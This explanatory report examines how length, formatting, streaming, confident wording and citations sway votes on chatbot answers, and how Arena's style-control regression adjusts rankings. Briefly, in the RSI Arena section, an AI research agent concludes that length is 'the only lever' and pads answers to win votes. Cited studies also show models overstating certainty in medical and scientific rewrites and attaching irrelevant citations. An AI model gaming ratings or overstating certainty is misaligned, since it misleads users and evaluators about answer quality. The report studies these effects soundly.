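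Bold text also mattered less in longer conversations. In an analysis of formatting alone, it raised the odds of winning by 30.1% when people voted after one exchange and by 7.4% when they voted after several. People who have watched a model handle corrections and follow-up questions may have less need to judge it by appearance. The difference may also reflect who chooses to continue, since those users may be more careful readers or have harder questions.

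Two experiments on other kinds of text suggest that layout affects reading effort more than comprehension. In *Reasoning Consensus* (2026), participants saw an AI system's answer with its reasoning laid out as a debate transcript, as 12 separate attempts with a vote count, or as a graph. They answered comprehension questions about equally well with all three (79% to 82%), but rated the graph 0.9 points less effortful than the vote count on a five-point scale. The test had only 108 trials, and the three layouts did not contain exactly the same reasoning. *Scrollytelling as an Alternative Format for Privacy Policies* (2026) tested 454 people on privacy policies. Those who read a policy as an animated, scrolling story got about 76% of the questions right, and those who read it as a table modelled on a nutrition label scored 2.5 percentage points higher.

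Neither experiment asked people which version was the better answer.

### The same words, delivered differently

Few published experiments have shown people the same chatbot answer in different lengths or layouts and asked them to judge it. Researchers have done this more often with automated judges, as in the list experiment by Zhang and colleagues. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) describes a benchmark that rewrites research ideas in different styles while keeping their content, to see whether automated judges' scores change. Arena also reports that style strongly affects its rankings, but its evidence comes from ordinary votes, where the answers differ in content too.

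The closest experiment with people concerns how an answer appears on screen. Chatbots normally stream their answers, showing the words as the model produces them. In March 2026, Compar:IA began sometimes reusing a stored answer when a model had already answered the same opening prompt. A random draw decided whether the user watched the model write a new answer or saw the stored one appear almost at once. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) used this draw as a natural experiment.

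In a comparison of answers to the same prompt, showing a stored answer all at once instead of streaming it lowered its chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points, excluding ties. Because the two answers could differ in wording, a second comparison used 265 texts that had appeared both ways. The same text won 57% of its votes when it was streamed and 29% when it appeared all at once. Voters also described it as less complete, more superficial and more often incorrect in the latter case.

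This is strong evidence that presentation can change people's judgment of a chatbot answer, and that the reasons they give can be wrong. Anyone who said the instant version was less complete was wrong about the text, but they may have read it less thoroughly. Words that appear gradually are easier to follow, while people are more likely to skim a full page of text.

The other explanation is that people value a result more when they see the work behind it. Chen and colleagues compare the result to the labour illusion, which Buell and Norton described in 2011. Users of simulated travel sites valued identical search results more if they had watched a display of the search in progress. Streaming may similarly make an answer look as if the model had written it for the user, while an instant one looks like a stock reply. It is not possible to tell from the votes how much of the effect comes from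 this and how much from easier reading.

Streamed answers did no better in the vote when heavy traffic slowed them down, and the data rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 percentage points from doubling the wait. This casts doubt on Scale AI's suggestion that people take a delay as a sign of deeper thought. Its users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, but the company acknowledged that some unmeasured factor might explain the pattern. Slower models may have given better answers.

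Compar:IA could use the same kind of random draw to show a stored answer with or without its bold type and headers. Zilinskas and colleagues predict that if formatting helps voters find what matters in an answer, adding it should change more votes after a single exchange than after a long conversation.

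## Confident wording and citations

Streaming an answer or adding bold type doesn't change its claims. Confident wording is harder to separate from content, because "this drug may help" and "this drug helps" are different claims. The word "may" makes the answer more accurate when the evidence is weak. But when a chatbot uses the same confident tone for guesses and well-established facts, readers can't use tone to tell them apart.

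### Tone and calibration

People or chatbots are calibrated if they are right as often as their stated confidence implies. For example, about 90% of the statements they call 90% certain should be true. They can sound confident whether or not they are calibrated.

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions. It labels 50 answers "90% sure", and 35 of those (70%) are right. It labels the other 50 "60% sure", and 30 of those (60%) are right. The lower label is accurate, but the higher one overstates the chatbot's accuracy by 20 percentage points. Researchers often summarise such gaps as the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

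ECE = (50/100) × |0.90 − 0.70| + (50/100) × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.10

A second chatbot labels every answer "65% sure" and gets 65 of the 100 right. Its ECE is zero, but its labels don't help users decide which answers to trust. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, often with the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The second chatbot's AUC is 0.5, which is no better than guessing. The first chatbot is less well calibrated but has a slightly higher AUC, about 0.55.

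### Assertive answers and missed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether an assertive tone hides mistakes. They had several language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions told the models to sound authoritative, or to sound cautious and unfamiliar with the topic. Other instructions asked for simple or complex language. One group of crowd workers rated the answers' quality and another marked their errors. The researchers also checked 300 answers themselves.

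The table shows the percentage of answers in which each group found a factual error, leaving out answers that refused the request.

| Style of answer | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers reported fewer errors in the assertive answers than in the cautious ones, while the researchers found more. The crowd workers' error rate was more than half the researchers' rate for cautious answers but less than a tenth of it for assertive answers. The crowd workers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, so they could have found many of the errors they missed.

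The researchers' own figures are rough. They checked only about 60 answers in each style, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% is probably about 6 faulty answers versus 14, which could be due to chance. But even if assertive and cautious answers contained the same number of errors, the crowd workers' reports should not have fallen by two-thirds.

The instructions changed the content of the answers as well as their tone. The cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and the remaining cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. One cautious answer to a question about how to make sloe gin disclaimed any knowledge of the drink and described how to make ordinary gin instead.

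Raters gave higher quality ratings to answers they found more assertive, with a correlation of 0.68. This may be partly because good answers need less hedging. But the raters also had trouble judging accuracy separately from their general impression. When Hosking and colleagues included answers written for a different prompt, raters marked them as less factual, although being off topic does not make a statement false. Wu and Aji's crowd workers seem to have similarly confused accuracy with other qualities when they rated long answers as more accurate.

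Training on such ratings could make chatbots more assertive. Meta's Llama 2, which was trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command models at the same rated quality. Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

### What users think a model knows

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so researchers can measure how much probability it gave the answer it produced. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, call this model confidence. They compared it with how likely readers thought an answer was to be right, judging only from its text.

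In the first part of the study, 122 people each judged 40 answers with ordinary explanations. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Model confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78, but readers' estimates had an AUC of only about 0.6. The models' probabilities were therefore useful for deciding which answers to doubt, but readers got little of that information from the explanations.

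Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy, especially on the multiple-choice questions. This may be partly because the researchers chose questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, which probably overrepresented hard ones. GPT-3.5 got only 55% right, so a reader who knew roughly how well it did on ordinary questions might have overestimated it here. But the choice of questions does not explain why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

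In the second part, another 179 people saw answers that began with some version of "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Each answer came with a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the median lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words. The researchers rotated the nine versions across participants, so different people judged the same answer at different lengths.

People trusted an answer more when it had a short explanation than when it had none, and most when the explanation was long. But they became no better at spotting wrong answers, with an average AUC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for none.

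An expert might use a longer explanation to find a flaw in the reasoning. These participants mostly lacked the knowledge to do so, and those who rated themselves as more knowledgeable did no better.

Readers also responded strongly to the stated confidence, although the researchers had assigned it without regard to whether the answer was right. The researchers then simulated a chatbot that says "I am not sure" when its probability for the answer is low, by keeping only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. Readers' calibration and discrimination were both better in these ratings. The simulation may underestimate the benefit, because nobody in the study used a chatbot with reliable hedges for long enough to learn to rely on them.

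Better judgments of the answers did not lead to better decisions. In the multiple-choice experiments, people also chose an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they picked something else, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not raise people's accuracy either, since knowing that an answer is doubtful helps little without another way to find the right one.

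### Programmers and wrong answers

Programmers do have another way to check an answer, because they can run the code. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues tested how well this protects them. They put 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They found errors in 52% of the answers and unnecessary material in 77%. These rates are now out of date, but the accompanying experiment on how people judged the answers is still useful.

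Twelve programmers compared ChatGPT's answers with human answers from Stack Overflow, shown in the same format. They could search the web and test code, but could not look up the same question on Stack Overflow or enter it into ChatGPT. They preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time and failed to recognise wrong answers 39% of the time.

Of the ChatGPT answers the programmers preferred, 77% were wrong. ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions incorrectly, so about 63% of the preferred answers would have been wrong if correctness had made no difference to the programmers' preferences. They made too few choices for the gap between 63% and 77% to mean much. But if they had been good at spotting ChatGPT's errors, the share of wrong answers should have been well below 63%.

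In interviews, seven of the twelve participants said that logical, insightful explanations and easy-to-read solutions had led them to believe wrong answers. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, although the researchers found no significant link between familiarity with a topic and missed errors. Four liked ChatGPT's polite, well-structured language. One participant said of ChatGPT, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something." Two participants preferred the casual style of the human answers.

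Across 2,000 other pairs of answers, Kabir and colleagues found that ChatGPT's answers scored 13% higher than the human ones on a measure of confident, influential language. Human answers more often warned about side effects. But the programmers may also have been reacting to who they thought had written each answer, because they correctly identified ChatGPT's 81% of the time.

The participants suggested that ChatGPT add links to official documentation, so that they could check its answers more easily.

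### Citations as decoration

A citation helps readers check a claim only if they open it, but readers who don't may still take the link as a sign that a source supports the claim. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined how citations affect votes in *Search Arena*, their paper on the section of Arena for chatbots that search the web. Over seven weeks in spring 2025, they collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes covering 13 models.

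They added the difference in the number of citations to the Bradley-Terry model, as Zilinskas and colleagues did with formatting. The citation coefficient was 0.209, so a one-unit difference on the researchers' normalised scale was associated with about 23% higher odds of winning (exp(0.209) ≈ 1.23). The length coefficient was 0.334, which corresponds to about 40% higher odds.

Citations mattered most when users asked for an analysis. They made no significant difference when users asked for guidance, such as help with debugging, perhaps because people can test the advice.

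An answer with more citations may simply be better researched. The researchers therefore tested whether the cited pages supported the claims attached to them:

- They took about 100 conversations for each of eight kinds of request and downloaded more than 20,000 cited pages.
- A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, split the answers into claims and matched each claim with its link.
- The same model then labelled each page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or being irrelevant to it. Human experts checked some of the results.
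- The researchers counted each kind of citation in every answer and added the counts to the Bradley-Terry model.

Voters favoured answers with irrelevant citations about as much as answers with supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29, respectively). Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

This is suggestive evidence that voters partly reward the mere presence of citations. But the labels had no category for partial support, so "irrelevant" citations included some to loosely related pages and some to pages that fell slightly short of supporting the claim. Readers might still find such pages useful. Answers with more citations of any kind also tend to make more claims, and voters may have liked the additional claims rather than the citations. Miroyan and colleagues describe their analysis as correlational. An experiment could test the effect of citations by showing voters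 the same text with its links removed, or with some of them pointing to unrelated pages.

In principle, a citation is a better signal than bold type because readers can catch a bad citation with a single click. How much this deters careless citing depends on how many people click. Suppose an answer has six citations, two of them irrelevant, and one voter in ten opens one at random. Only about 3% of voters will find a bad link (1/10 × 2/6). A model that cites carelessly then loses very few votes, and citations become another case of pooling, in which weak models can look as well sourced as strong ones.

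Answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse with voters, while those citing technology sites, community blogs and social media did slightly better, so voters did not simply favour sources with a reputation for reliability. The researchers read some of the losing answers and found that Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or unsuitable for recent events. Some voters may have noticed this in the sources, or they may only have noticed that the answers were less helpful.

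The researchers also entered Gemini 2.5 Pro in Arena's ordinary section with and without web search, and hid its citations. The version with search won 143 battles, lost 156 and tied 245. In the search section, where answers normally show their citations, a version without search won 90 battles against models that had it and lost 126. Visible citations may have contributed to this result, but people in the search section also ask more questions that need current information. Search helped with factual questions even when the citations were hidden, so visible citations don't explain all of its advantage.

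### From "may" to "is"

Chatbots can also make other people's writing sound more certain. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, studied how language models rewrite scientific and medical text. In one example, a radiology report gave a chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for a feature on a scan. A model's paraphrase dropped the doubt and attributed the feature to the disease.

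The researchers had five models paraphrase 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 from radiology reports. The models also rewrote the scientific sentences as newspaper reports and simplified the radiology sentences for patients. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, compared each rewrite with its original and judged which expressed more certainty. The table shows how often certainty changed in either direction.

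| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | Medicine, paraphrased | Medicine, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

These percentages include slight changes, and certainty is hard to judge. In a check with 129 people, participants agreed only weakly with one another, though GPT-5.4 mini matched their average opinion better than a typical participant did. Some of the recorded changes may therefore be noise. But random noise should produce about as many decreases as increases, and most of the models made text more certain 1.5 to 2 times as often as less certain. The main exception was Llama, which made scientific text more certain about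 as often as less certain, and made medical statements less certain more often than it made them more certain.

Newspaper style explains part of the increase. Claude and Gemini often used phrases such as "Researchers have discovered" instead of more tentative wording. Human journalists do this too, but when Belem and colleagues applied the same test to human-written news reports on the same findings, certainty had changed in only 24% of them. The comparison is loose because the journalists had other aims and more context.

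Changes in certainty can build up when a model repeatedly rewrites its own output. Claude Haiku 4.5 had increased the certainty of 20% of sentences after one paraphrase of medical text and 40% after five. In scientific text, most of the change came with the first rewrite.

Larger models were not reliably better at preserving certainty. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of the scientific sentences it rewrote as news, compared with 75% for the smaller Haiku, but the full GPT-5.4 did no better than the nano version. Telling models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the original certainty reduced the average rate of such changes in news from 64% to 42%. Increases and decreases were then about equally common, so the instructions removed most of the bias towards certainty, but they still left many sentences overstated or understated.

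Readers may not notice, and may even prefer the rewritten text. In *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026), 69 people with a background in machine learning or related technical work rated summaries of research papers. They found summaries edited by a language model clearer and more trustworthy than the human originals, and gave the lowest ratings to those it wrote from scratch. The study did not measure certainty, so the edited summaries may have seemed more trustworthy because the text was clearer or because the claims sounded stronger.

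### Benefits and costs of hedging

A well-placed hedge should make people less likely to accept a wrong answer without making them less likely to accept a right one. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) tested this in a task where people worked with an AI system over a series of turns. In one condition, the researchers added hedges to exactly the turns where the AI was wrong. People accepted 34% of the wrong turns, compared with 59% without hedges. They accepted 74% of the right turns, compared with 79% without hedges, a small difference that could be due to chance.

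A real chatbot's uncertainty does not exactly match its errors. In another condition, hedges were based on the AI's own uncertainty, and 13 of the 42 hedged turns were right. Acceptance fell by about 16 percentage points on hedged wrong turns and by about 18 points across all right turns. Neither drop was statistically significant, so these estimates are rough.

They still show how the benefits and harms might compare. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 70 are right and 30 wrong. With perfectly placed hedges, people would accept seven or eight fewer wrong answers (25% of 30) and three or four fewer right ones (5% of 70). With hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty, which might fall on 25 of the wrong answers, they would accept four fewer wrong answers (16% of 25) and 13 fewer right ones (18% of 70). These hedges would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did more than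 three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which might be true in medicine but probably isn't for trivia questions.

The way a chatbot shows uncertainty also affects how people use its answers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared marking uncertainty on individual words, on the relations an answer described, and on the answer as a whole. Marks on individual words made people agree with the AI more often without helping them find its errors. When relations were marked, people opened fewer links, did fewer web searches, and reported relying more on the AI. These marks may work like unread citations. Seeing that the system discloses its doubts may make people feel less need to check for themselves.

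Moderate hedging can increase trust. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites a study by Xu and colleagues in which people trusted a system more when it expressed medium uncertainty. Someone who admits some doubt may seem more honest about the rest of what they say.

In *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), people relied heavily on chatbots' unhedged answers, whether or not the answers expressed certainty. When the researchers prompted chatbots to state their confidence, an average of 47% of the confident answers were wrong.

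Zhou and colleagues also found that the people whose preferences are used to train models are biased against text that expresses uncertainty. This is a problem for any system that learns from votes, because hedging and brevity are easier to notice than factual errors.

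## Style control on the Arena leaderboard

Since August 2024, Arena has offered a second ranking that estimates how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting. The method adapts one that researchers built a few months earlier for an automated judge.

### Comparing answers at equal length

AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with baseline answers also written by GPT-4 Turbo. For each pair, the judge gives a probability that the model's answer is better, and the model's win rate is the average of these probabilities. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that length could easily change the win rate. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 64.3% when they asked it for as much detail as possible and 22.9% when they asked it to be concise.

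They then fitted a formula that predicts the judge's choices:

log-odds that the judge prefers the model = strength + φ × tanh(d/s) + difficulty

Strength is the model's general advantage over the baseline. The difference in length between the two answers is d, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The last term allows for instructions that the baseline handles unusually well or badly. The function tanh levels off at 1 and −1, so each further increase in the length difference has less effect (tanh(1) is 0.76 and tanh(2) is 0.96). The coefficient φ, estimated separately for each model, measures how strongly length goes with winning.

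The length-controlled win rate is the average of the predicted probabilities over all the instructions, with d set to zero to remove the middle term. GPT-4 Turbo then scored 51.6% with detailed answers and 41.9% with concise ones. The adjustment had less effect on some other models. Anthropic's Claude 2.1 had gained 15 percentage points by giving detailed answers instead of concise ones, and it still gained 12 after the adjustment. Its concise answers may have left out something useful, or the formula may not have removed all of the judge's bias.

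Models that gave short answers rose in the new ranking. A June 2023 version of GPT-4 went up 20 places, while a Mistral model fine-tuned by the company Snorkel, whose answers were more than twice as long, went down eight. Across 38 models, the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's increased from 0.94 to 0.98. This suggests that the automated judge had favoured length more than Arena's voters did. The closer match does not rule out length bias in the adjusted scores, because Arena's voters also like long answers.

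A developer could also exploit the adjustment. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, leaving intact only those that did well at about the baseline's length. The formula attributed the losses to shortness and predicted that the model would do well at equal length, so its win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. The researchers therefore added a penalty that keeps φ small unless the data strongly support a larger value. This lowered the win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the original 3.7%.

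*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that AlpacaEval's official leaderboard ranks models by the adjusted win rate, and that the adjustment changes the average without changing any individual verdict. If the judge preferred a padded answer to a better short one, that mistake stays in the data. Arena-Hard, another benchmark with an automated judge, has a similar option. In one test reported in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), turning it on lowered a model's score on hard prompts from 20.4 to 17.3.

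### Arena's regression

In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* applied the same idea to human votes. (LMSYS is the research group that started Chatbot Arena.) For every battle, the researchers counted the tokens, markdown headers, bold elements and lists in each answer. They then calculated the relative difference in each count:

relative difference = (A − B)/(A + B)

Dividing by the sum makes 20 extra tokens matter more in a short answer than in a long one. The relative difference between answers of 520 and 500 tokens is 20/1,020, or about 0.02, while for answers of 40 and 20 tokens it is 20/60, or about 0.33. The formula works less well for headers and bold type, which many answers lack. If answer B has no headers, the relative difference is 1 whether answer A has one header or twenty.

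The researchers normalised these four differences and added them to the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds that A wins = (a − b) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Each z is a normalised style difference and each γ is its coefficient, as in the Compar:IA analysis. When every z is zero, only a − b remains, so the strengths apply to a battle between answers with the same measured style. Each γ is the same for every model, unlike AlpacaEval's φ.

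| Adjusting for | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If normalising means scaling each difference to a standard deviation of one, then a length advantage of one standard deviation multiplies a model's odds of winning by exp(0.249), or 1.28. Between equally strong models, that raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 56% (1.28/2.28). On the leaderboard's scale, it equals 43 points (400 × log₁₀ 1.28). The same advantage adds only about 5 points for lists, 4 for headers and 3 for bold type. A model one standard deviation ahead of its opponent on all four would gain 56 points.

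The amount of text one unit represents depends on how much the answers vary in length. For example, if the relative difference in length had a standard deviation of 0.3, one unit would be the difference between answers of 650 and 350 tokens.

LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant factor and that markdown had only secondary effects. The coefficient for lists drops from 0.111 to 0.031 when length is controlled for, which suggests that most of the apparent effect of lists was due to length. This ranking may not hold everywhere, since bold type had a slightly larger effect than length in the French votes from Compar:IA.

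### Which models moved

Adjusting for style changed many ranks, though OpenAI's chatgpt-4o-latest stayed first.

| Model | Raw rank | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (August) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

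Five of these models shared sixth place in the raw ranking because Arena ties models whose scores are too close to separate. When so many scores are nearly equal, a modest change can move a model many places, so Grok-2-mini's score probably changed less than its fall from 6th to 18th suggests.

With style control, Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th on Arena's hard prompts, and GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th. Llama 3.1 405B moved only from 4th to 3rd on hard prompts and kept the same rank overall, although LMSYS said it rose substantially.

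The researchers had begun by asking why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low, "when anecdotal experience suggests otherwise". The adjusted ranking matched that experience, but this is weak confirmation because the same experience had led them to look for an adjustment.

### A small invented example

To see what the regression can recover, suppose models A and B meet in 1,000 battles, and the only style difference is which answer is longer.

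| Longer answer | Battles | A wins |
|---|---|---|
| A's | 800 | 600 (75%) |
| B's | 200 | 100 (50%) |

Let z be 1 when A's answer is longer and −1 when B's is. Write the gap in strength, a − b, as g. Odds of three to one have a logarithm of 1.10, and even odds have a logarithm of 0, so the formula has to satisfy two equations:

g + γ = 1.10

g − γ = 0

Both g and γ are therefore 0.55. At equal length, A's odds of winning would be exp(0.55), or 1.73 to one, a lead of 95 points. A won 700 of the 1,000 raw votes, a lead of 147 points, so style control reduces its lead by 52 points.

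This correction is right if voters like long answers. But suppose an answer is longer only when it includes a necessary step that the other leaves out, and voters reward the step and don't care about length. The table would look the same, and the regression would still remove 52 points, although A had earned them by leaving out fewer steps. No analysis of this table can distinguish the two cases. The researchers would need to record whether each answer contained the step, or run an experiment that varied length while keeping the content the same.

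LMSYS acknowledges the problem and gives the example of a reasoning question, where explaining each step may make an answer both longer and better. The group calls length a confounder, while Dubois and colleagues call it a mediator, meaning that it lies on the path from the model to the vote. "Mediator" fits better, because some models tend to write long answers, and that length may then win votes. The confounder here is thoroughness, which makes answers longer and also wins votes apart from length. Arena's regression has no measure of thoroughness, so the length coefficient includes some of its effect.

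The regression also adjusts only for the style features it measures. Suppose A is always cheerful, and this multiplies its odds of winning by 1.2. Since the formula has no term for tone, the effect counts as part of A's strength, and 32 of its 95 adjusted points come from cheerfulness.

A different difficulty arises when a model's style barely varies. Suppose A's answer is longer in 990 of the 1,000 battles, and A wins 70% of those. Its adjusted lead now depends heavily on the other ten:

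| A's wins in the ten battles where B's answer is longer | A's adjusted lead |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0 points |
| 5 | 74 points |
| 7 | 147 points |

Four votes out of a thousand determine whether A is level with B or far ahead. If A's answers were always longer than B's, it would be impossible to separate A's strength from the effect of length using this data.

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) raises this objection against AlpacaEval. It says that every model must give at least some long and some short answers, a condition statisticians call positivity, but AlpacaEval does not check for this. The researchers suspected that this had made the adjusted score of one of their own models inaccurate, since training had lengthened its answers by an average of 1,883 characters. They suggest prompting such models to write longer or shorter answers so that answers of different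 lengths can be compared.

Arena partly avoids this problem because it estimates its style coefficients from battles between all the models. If votes on other models put γ at 0.25, A's lead in the second example is 104 points however the ten unusual battles turn out. But this assumes that voters respond to A's extra length as they do to other models'. If A's extra words are mostly padding and other models' are mostly useful, the shared coefficient will be wrong for A.

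### Length and strength in real votes

In the blog post *chatbot arena analysis*, Liu (2026) tested how far length is a proxy for quality in about 98,000 real Arena battles. Liu predicted the winner from style alone, using 11 features such as word count, bold text and hedging. The predictions had an AUC of 0.656, where 0.5 is guessing. When Liu included only battles between models with nearly equal overall win rates, the coefficient for word count fell from 0.58 to 0.14. Much of the apparent effect of length had therefore come from stronger models writing more.

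Arena's regression avoids much of this problem because it estimates each model's strength alongside the style coefficients. The problem remains when the same model writes both thorough and incomplete answers, as in the first invented example.

When two models were evenly matched, style only weakly predicted the winner, with an AUC of 0.585. Liu's conclusion that formatting decides these battles is therefore too strong. Style was a better predictor than which models were competing (0.53), but Liu had chosen battles in which knowing the models would be almost useless.

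After Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted the Compar:IA votes, the correlation between a model's rating and how much formatting it used fell from 0.60 to 0.46. The change in each model's rating was almost perfectly negatively correlated with its formatting (−0.98), so the adjustment worked as designed, whether it removed bias or quality.

### Choosing what to adjust for

The cheerful model in the invented example has real counterparts. In April 2025, Arena added emoji count and tone to its style features. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted tone into five classes, from very negative to very positive. After this change, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while the more neutral Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%.

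Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Arena suggests this is because some users ask for insults, with prompts such as "Roast me". A formula that treats a harsh tone only as style would then fail to credit models for following the request. These win rates are not adjusted for the strength of the models, so some of the advantage of a positive tone may come from stronger models using it more often.

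The style-controlled ranking has been Arena's default view since May 2025 (Huang, Wang et al., *RSI Arena*, 2026). LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes from April to July 2025, found that the style coefficients were fairly stable over time.

Arena made an exception for chatbots that search the web. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), it went back to the plain Bradley-Terry model as their default in August 2025 because style seemed to affect votes differently in search. One possible reason is that search answers contain citations, which the four original features don't measure and which Miroyan and colleagues had found to be associated with winning.

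In May 2026, Arena extended the regression beyond the style of an answer by adding terms for two biases. It had begun turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles partway through, and it found both biases in those votes. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if a model from the same developer had written the earlier part of the conversation.

The second bias had a precedent. In the 2025 data, LMArena found that Google's Gemini models did worse in later votes in a conversation, when they often had to continue from another model's answer. They did better if the previous answer came from another Gemini model.

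These corrections use the same mathematics as the correction for length, but they are easier to defend. An answer is no better for being on the left, so correcting for position cannot remove any quality. A model that continues well from a related model's answer may give the user a more coherent conversation. But that advantage depends on which model the user happened to be talking to, so it makes sense to leave it out of a general ranking.

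Loading time is harder to classify. Scale AI adjusts for it on its own leaderboard, along with length and markdown. Adjusting for loading time alone moved the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons at length before answering from second place to seventh, while adjusting for all three moved it to third. If people merely associate waiting with quality, the original rank was too high. But reasoning takes time, and Scale AI found that it helped Claude models on difficult prompts, so the adjustment may also penalise a model for time it spent improving its answer.

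### New estimates from RSI Arena

*RSI Arena*, an experiment from October 2026, gives new estimates of the style coefficients. Huang and colleagues had ten AI models act as research agents. Each agent trained a chatbot from the same NVIDIA base model, and people then compared the chatbots in blind battles at a conference and online. The agents then received the votes on their chatbots and had three more days to improve the chatbots before a second round. NVIDIA's own finished version of the model, NVIDIA Instruct, competed in both rounds.

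The researchers used the same four features as Arena and estimated the coefficients from 795 votes in the first round and 1,096 in the second. The brackets show 95% intervals, and the last row is the sum of the four coefficients.

| Feature | Arena, 2024 | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 (−0.036 to 0.370) | 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.294 (0.118 to 0.485) | 0.222 (0.065 to 0.366) |
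| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 (−0.190 to 0.174) | 0.117 (−0.016 to 0.252) |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.223 (0.030 to 0.445) | −0.007 (−0.162 to 0.164) |
| Sum | 0.323 | 0.679 | 0.726 |

Bold type seemed to matter only in the first round, and length only in the second. With so few votes, it is hard to separate the effects of features that usually occur together in the regression. The combined effect of the four features is steadier. An answer one standard deviation ahead on all of them would gain 118 points in the first round and 126 in the second.

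Both figures are about twice the 56 points from Arena's coefficients, but the units may differ. Some of the agents' chatbots wrote extremely short answers, so one standard deviation of length was probably a larger gap than on Arena. The voters and prompts also differed.

Style control only slightly weakened the link between length and ratings. Across the ten chatbots in the first round, the correlation between typical answer length and rating fell from 0.78 to 0.72. Either the models that wrote longer answers also wrote better ones, or the regression corrected too little.

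The chatbot trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came last in the first round, when its median answer was only 61 tokens long. In the second round its median answer was 508 tokens, and its raw rating went from 386 points below NVIDIA Instruct's to 81 points below, a gain of 305 points. With style control, the gain was 172 points.

If the correction were perfect, that figure would reflect only real improvement. Some real improvement is plausible, since a 61-token answer often has to leave out something useful. But one of the ten agents had concluded from the votes that length was "the only lever", and the adjusted rating does not measure how much of a gain comes from better content.

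Benchmarks do not show whether the raw or the adjusted ranking is better. In the first round, the chatbots' progress on capability benchmarks correlated at 0.73 with their raw ratings and 0.72 with their adjusted ones. In the second, the correlations were 0.19 and 0.30, both too weak to distinguish from chance with ten models. On Compar:IA, the adjustment slightly weakened the link with benchmarks.

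### Which ranking to use

Much of the disagreement about style control goes away once people understand what each ranking measures. The raw ranking predicts which model's answers people will prefer as written. The adjusted ranking addresses a hypothetical question, which *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), the Arena-Hard paper, puts as "What would the preference be if everyone has the same style?"

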